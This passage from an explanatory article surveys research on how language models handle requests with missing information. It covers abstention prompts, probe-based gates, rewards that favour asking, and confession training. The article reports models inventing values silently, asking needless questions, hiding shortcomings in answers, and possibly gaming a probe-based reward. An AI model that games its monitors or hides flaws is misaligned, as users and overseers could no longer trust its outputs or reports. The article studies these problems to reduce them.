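| Training | The weights, plus examples or a reward | Nothing, since training could create a signal | Needless abstention, or a lesson too narrow to cover other gaps |

### Asking in the prompt

Hints sharply raised abstention in the experiments on passages, and they can also work on a model whose training gave it no reason to abstain. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B only on solvable problems, then gave it unanswerable word problems. Its average score implies that it abstained, or did something better such as asking, on at most 18% of them. When they added one sentence telling it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it scored 74% on a simple count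 of correct abstentions.

That test included no solvable problems, so it can't show how many solvable problems the hint would have made the model decline. The usual weakness of prompts is that they cause needless objections, as in Wagner's experiment with false assumptions. The wording also matters. When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3 8B to express its uncertainty, it scored only 9.6 out of 100 on their main test of missing premises.

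### When a gate is worth having

A gate runs a probe on each request and changes what the assistant does if the score passes a threshold, for example by making it ask a question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 booking requests lack a detail. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct.

The figure is low because incomplete requests are rare. If half of the 1,000 requests lacked a detail, the same probe would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers often test probes on evenly balanced sets, which makes a gate look much more precise than it would be on ordinary traffic.

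Whether 95 needless questions are too many depends on how much harm an invented detail does. The table compares that gate with a stricter one, which catches 60% of incomplete requests and flags 2% of complete ones. The unit of harm is one needless question, and the table ignores the small inconvenience of a needed question.

| Cost of one invented detail | No gate | Strict gate | Loose gate | Always ask |
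|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **25** | 29 | 97.5 | 950 |
| 3 | 150 | **79** | 110 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 419 | **195** | 950 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 4,019 | 1,095 | **950** |

For a draft email that the user will read anyway, a made-up detail may do less harm than an interruption, and it is best to use no gate. For a non-refundable ticket, the loose gate or even a standard confirmation question is better. If an invented detail is as bad as *d* needless questions, asking is worthwhile when the probability that a detail is missing exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). That threshold is 25% for *d* = 3 and about 5% for *d* = 20.

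The average harm from inventing a value also depends on how often the model's guess is right. If "one passenger" is correct nine times out of ten, guessing it does on average a tenth of the harm that a wrong value does. With a single threshold for the whole request, the model would therefore ask either too often about passengers or too rarely about dates.

These figures assume that the model would have fabricated a value in all 50 incomplete requests. Suppose instead that it would have asked for the missing information in 30 of them, and that the probe catches all 30. The loose gate then prevents only 15 fabrications and still causes 95 needless questions, so it is worth using only if an invented detail does more harm than about six needless questions. The probe still catches 90% of all incomplete requests, so a developer needs the fabricated-cases test to detect this problem before using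 a gate.

### What an alarm leaves open

A score of 0.9 for "something is missing" doesn't show whether the user left out the date of a trip or the destination. The system still has to work out which, because asking the wrong question doesn't help. It also has to decide how to respond. It should ask for a missing date, but assume a missing number of passengers and state that assumption openly. If it runs overnight with nobody to answer, it may have to stop. Asking is also useless for 84 ÷ 0, because no further information from the user would make it answerable.

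Steering a model by adding a direction can make it claim that something is wrong, as it did with impossible maths questions, but the direction doesn't indicate which field is empty. Steering every request would also affect the complete ones. A developer could steer only when a probe fires, but then it would be simpler to insert a sentence such as "The user may not have given a date", much as Probe&Prefill inserts one about tools.

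For tool calls, a developer can find out what is missing by running the probe at each field. If the score is high just before the model fills in `departure_date`, the system can use the field's name to ask the user for the date. Free-form requests have no list of fields, so a developer would need another way to generate candidates for the missing information.

### Rewarding a question above a refusal

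Training can directly target the choice of reply. Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve rewarded a verdict followed by abstention, while Tong and colleagues distinguish five kinds of reply to an incomplete problem and reward each differently. In one of their problems, Olivia answered all ten questions in a contest and scored 29, and the task is to find how many she got right. In the original version, a right answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got 7 right. The incomplete version leaves out these point values. The replies in the table are illustrations.

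| Kind of reply | Illustration | Reward in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | "How many points does each answer gain or lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | "If a right answer gains *a* and a wrong one loses *b*, she got (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give the points, so I can't tell." | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
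| Invents silently | "She got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |

They generated 120,000 incomplete problems for training. A language model listed the conditions that each step of a solution depended on, picked one that the answer needed, and removed or altered it. Another check discarded problems that could still be solved. Experts labelled 556 candidates, and 94.4% of those that passed this check were unanswerable. If the training set is similar, about one in 18 of its "incomplete" problems had enough information, and the reward encouraged the model to ask or abstain needlessly on those problems.

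In the main experiments, incomplete problems made up about 30% of the training mix. For comparison, Tong and colleagues trained the same models on solvable problems only, and on the same mix with a plain reward for "I don't know". The first score in the table comes from 274 human-verified incomplete problems, with GPT-5 sorting the replies. The second is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of ordinary school maths problems.

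| Model | Training | Incomplete problems (score) | Complete problems (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Solvable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Five-part reward | 51.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Solvable problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reward for "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | Five-part reward | 57.2 | 90.6% |
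| Llama 3.1 8B | Solvable problems only | 6.2 | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five-part reward | 53.6 | 81.4% |

Training on incomplete problems clearly helps, but it is less clear how much the five-part reward adds. A model that abstained on every incomplete problem would score 50, so Qwen3 8B's 51.7 could come from abstaining on nearly all of them, or from asking a question in half the cases and inventing numbers in the other half. Tong and colleagues report that abstention rose early in training and that conditional answers and questions then became more common, so the model did learn more than refusal. But the two 8B models average only two or three points above the score for always answering "I don't know", under a scoring rule that matches the training reward.

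Compared with training on solvable problems only, the five-part reward lowered accuracy on complete problems by 2.4 points for Qwen3 8B, 2.7 for Llama and 4.2 for Qwen3 14B. If 950 of 1,000 problems are complete, a 4.2-point drop means about 40 fewer correct answers, not far short of the 50 incomplete problems that the training was meant to fix. Tong and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers were needless questions and how many were ordinary mistakes. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell less on competition problems (0.4 points on AIME 2024), and its average on LiveBench, a broader test, didn't change.

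In shorter training runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 30% increased Qwen3 8B's score on such problems from 28.3 to 43.8 and lowered its GSM8K score by 2.4 points. Raising the share to 50% added another 9.4 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 8.0. The training mixture therefore works somewhat like a threshold that trades one score against the other, except that the developer can't adjust it after training.

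The ranking of replies suits maths better than bookings because it penalises every stated assumption. An assistant that assumes the user wants one seat, books it and says so has often done the most useful thing. Tong and colleagues also tested only the first reply, and nobody answered the model's questions, so we can't tell from the results whether the questions would have led to correct solutions.

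### Predicting whether an answer will help

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did let simulated users answer. They start from the observation that a question can reveal something about the user without helping the assistant make a choice. If two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the assistant choose between them, but asking when the user needs to arrive does.

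They measure the value of a question by running the conversation both ways from the same point, with the same simulated user and the same hidden goal:

1. In some runs, the system asks about a particular item, such as the arrival deadline, and the model continues with the answer.
2. In others, the model simply carries on, and may still ask something by itself.
3. The value of the question is the difference between the average task scores.

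If two runs with the question score 0.9 and 0.7, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.3, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the question is worth 0.4. This value also depends on the model, because a model that ignored the answer would not benefit. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring it as training changes the model.

A small network, called the controller, learns to predict this value. It takes last-layer hidden states from a frozen copy of the original model, one for the conversation and one for a candidate item. The candidates, up to six at a time, come from the task's own list of fields or from another frozen model that lists what might be missing. In use, the system asks about the item with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The controller therefore determines whether the system asks by predicting whether asking will improve the result, and it could do that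 well without any signal that represents the information as missing.

The same runs also train Qwen3 4B, the model that does the task. The table shows the trained model's results on IN3 and AskMind, two sets of requests with missing information, alongside those of the original model and a version trained on demonstrations.

| Measure | Original | Demonstrations | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN3: asks when the request is incomplete and proceeds when it is complete | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
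| IN3: missing details recovered, weighted by importance | 54.3% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| AskMind: final answer correct | 38.7% | 43.9% | 48.4% |
| AskMind: every missing point resolved | 24.2% | 25.7% | 34.9% |

CLEAT had the best average in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. In one AskMind problem, which they chose as an illustration, the user asks for an odd number *t* below 23 such that *t*(*t* + 2) equals 1 in modular arithmetic, but doesn't give the modulus. The model trained with CLEAT asked for the modulus, was told it was 23, and found *t* = 17 (17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1). Two models trained by other methods assumed a modulus and got the problem wrong.

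A model that asks questions can still answer before it has all the information it needs. In almost two thirds of the AskMind tasks (last row of the table), at least one missing point was still unresolved when the model answered.

Huang and colleagues don't separately report how often the model asked needless questions on complete requests, but their other figures imply a minimum. The model asked a question on 85.6% of the incomplete IN3 requests, and its accuracy over all requests was 83.95%. Its accuracy on the complete ones must therefore have been lower than 83.95%, so it asked a needless question on at least 16% of them. If four fifths of the requests were incomplete, the figure would be about 23%. In the stream of 1,000 bookings, a model with these rates would ask about 43 necessary questions and at least 152 needless ones.

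A developer could lower that number by penalizing questions. The method allows for such a penalty, but Huang and colleagues set it to zero unless the test specified one, so in much of the training a needless question had little downside beyond using up a turn of the conversation. They also relied on simulated users who answer whenever asked. Real users may lose patience, and nobody can rerun a real conversation from the same point to see how it would have gone without the question.

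Simpler gates gave uneven results. Huang and colleagues tried three that had an untrained model ask a question whenever a score for ambiguity, uncertainty or expected benefit passed a tuned threshold. On IN3, these gates reached 71.7% to 73.1%, better than no gate. But the ambiguity gate cut the model's success in a game of twenty questions from 49.1% to 20.3%. Removing CLEAT's own controller after training lowered scores by 0.4 to 6.1 points across six settings, and even without the controller, the model still beat every other method on travel planning. Training had therefore built much of the controller's benefit into the model itself.

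### Using a probe to choose training data

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, used a probe to predict whether each value in a tool call will be correct just before the model writes it. A probe would be most useful at that point for the flight date. On their own set of calls to cloud-networking software, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model gave to its own output.

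They used it to get more training data out of requests that nobody had labelled:

1. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of requests with known correct calls, and trained the probe on calls by that model.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote seven candidate calls for each unlabelled request.
3. They averaged the probe's scores over the fields in each call and kept the best call if its average passed a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.
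4. They trained the base model again on the original set plus the calls they had kept.

Across five models and seven sets of tool calls, the share of calls with every value right was 19.7% without training, 51.6% after the first fine-tuning and 59.6% after the last step. Keeping all the self-written calls instead of filtering them with the probe gave 53.9%, and filtering them by the model's own probabilities gave 44.2%. For two sets with deeply nested fields, also using the probe to choose between candidate calls when the model was in use added about 4.6 points.

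This teaches a model to find values that exist, not to ask for missing ones. Each test request has a correct call, and the information for it is in the request, the tool's description or the result of an earlier call. A probe for wrong values might well fire before the model writes an invented date, but Yu and colleagues didn't test requests where no correct value was available. Their probe doesn't transfer well even to other complete requests. On a different set of tool calls, its AUROC dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3 8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B.

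Averaging the scores over fields could also let a fabricated date through. If nine fields score 0.99 and the date scores 0.2, the average is 0.911, which passes a threshold of 0.9. The call would then go into the training data as a good example. Using the lowest score instead would avoid this but would discard more correct calls.

### Using a probe as the reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, go further and use probes to score Gemma 3 12B's behaviour during reinforcement learning. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and they target false statements in the model's long factual answers. No input is missing in these cases, though the model may be filling gaps in what it learned.

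One pair of probes finds each factual claim in an answer and estimates how likely it is to be false. If the estimate is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. A second pair of probes scores the retraction or correction, and the reward combines that score with checks that the text is readable and on topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels for all four probes and could search the web when labelling claims. Over the first 300 training steps, the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini judge everything.

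The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that needs the probes to keep running after training:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself.
- 35 points came from putting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from false claims that the model then successfully retracted or corrected.

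The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and no reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini to judge the final results, with much the same procedure that had produced the labels, but they checked some of its judgements by hand.

When the monitor was used as a gate, about 85% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. The model properly fixed or retracted 58% of the caught claims, or about a third of all false claims. The trained model still made about as many factual claims as the original, averaging 63.4 per answer (excluding the inserted corrections) compared with 63.6.

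Training a model on a probe's output may change the signal the probe reads, so that the probe stops working or the model learns to score well on it without behaving better. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could affect its reward only through the text it wrote. Afterwards they ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states to pick the best of 32 retractions or corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result.

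Yu and colleagues also checked a probe trained on one version of their model against the next version, where it reached 0.982, down from 0.986. They used the probe only to select training examples, which puts less pressure on the signal than using it as a reward. Neither check tested a probe for missing information.

### Confessing after the answer

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. This method doesn't read the model's hidden states. The reward for the report, called a confession, depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcoming. When the model hid a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted it in the confession, and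 training made the confessions modestly more honest.

In the flight example, the answer might be "I've booked 15 June" and the confession might be "The user gave no date, so I chose one." Confessions would reveal cases where the model registers the gap but its reply doesn't reflect this, and cases like the yarn problem, where the model mentions a flaw while reasoning but leaves it out of the answer.

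A confession may reveal a gap that the model had not registered when it answered, because the user's message is still in the conversation and the model can reread it and find no date. As with MASK's neutral question, the confession wouldn't show that the model had registered the gap when it filled in the date.

Rereading the conversation doesn't help when the gap is in the model's memory. In the Karpathy example, nothing in the question contradicts the answer, so a model confessing honestly would report no problem unless something else in the model marked the fact as doubtful.

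If the model confesses only after the booking, the traveller may not be able to return the ticket. For a tool call with consequences, the software would therefore have to ask for the confession after the model writes the call and before the call runs, and hold the booking if the model admits to making up a value.
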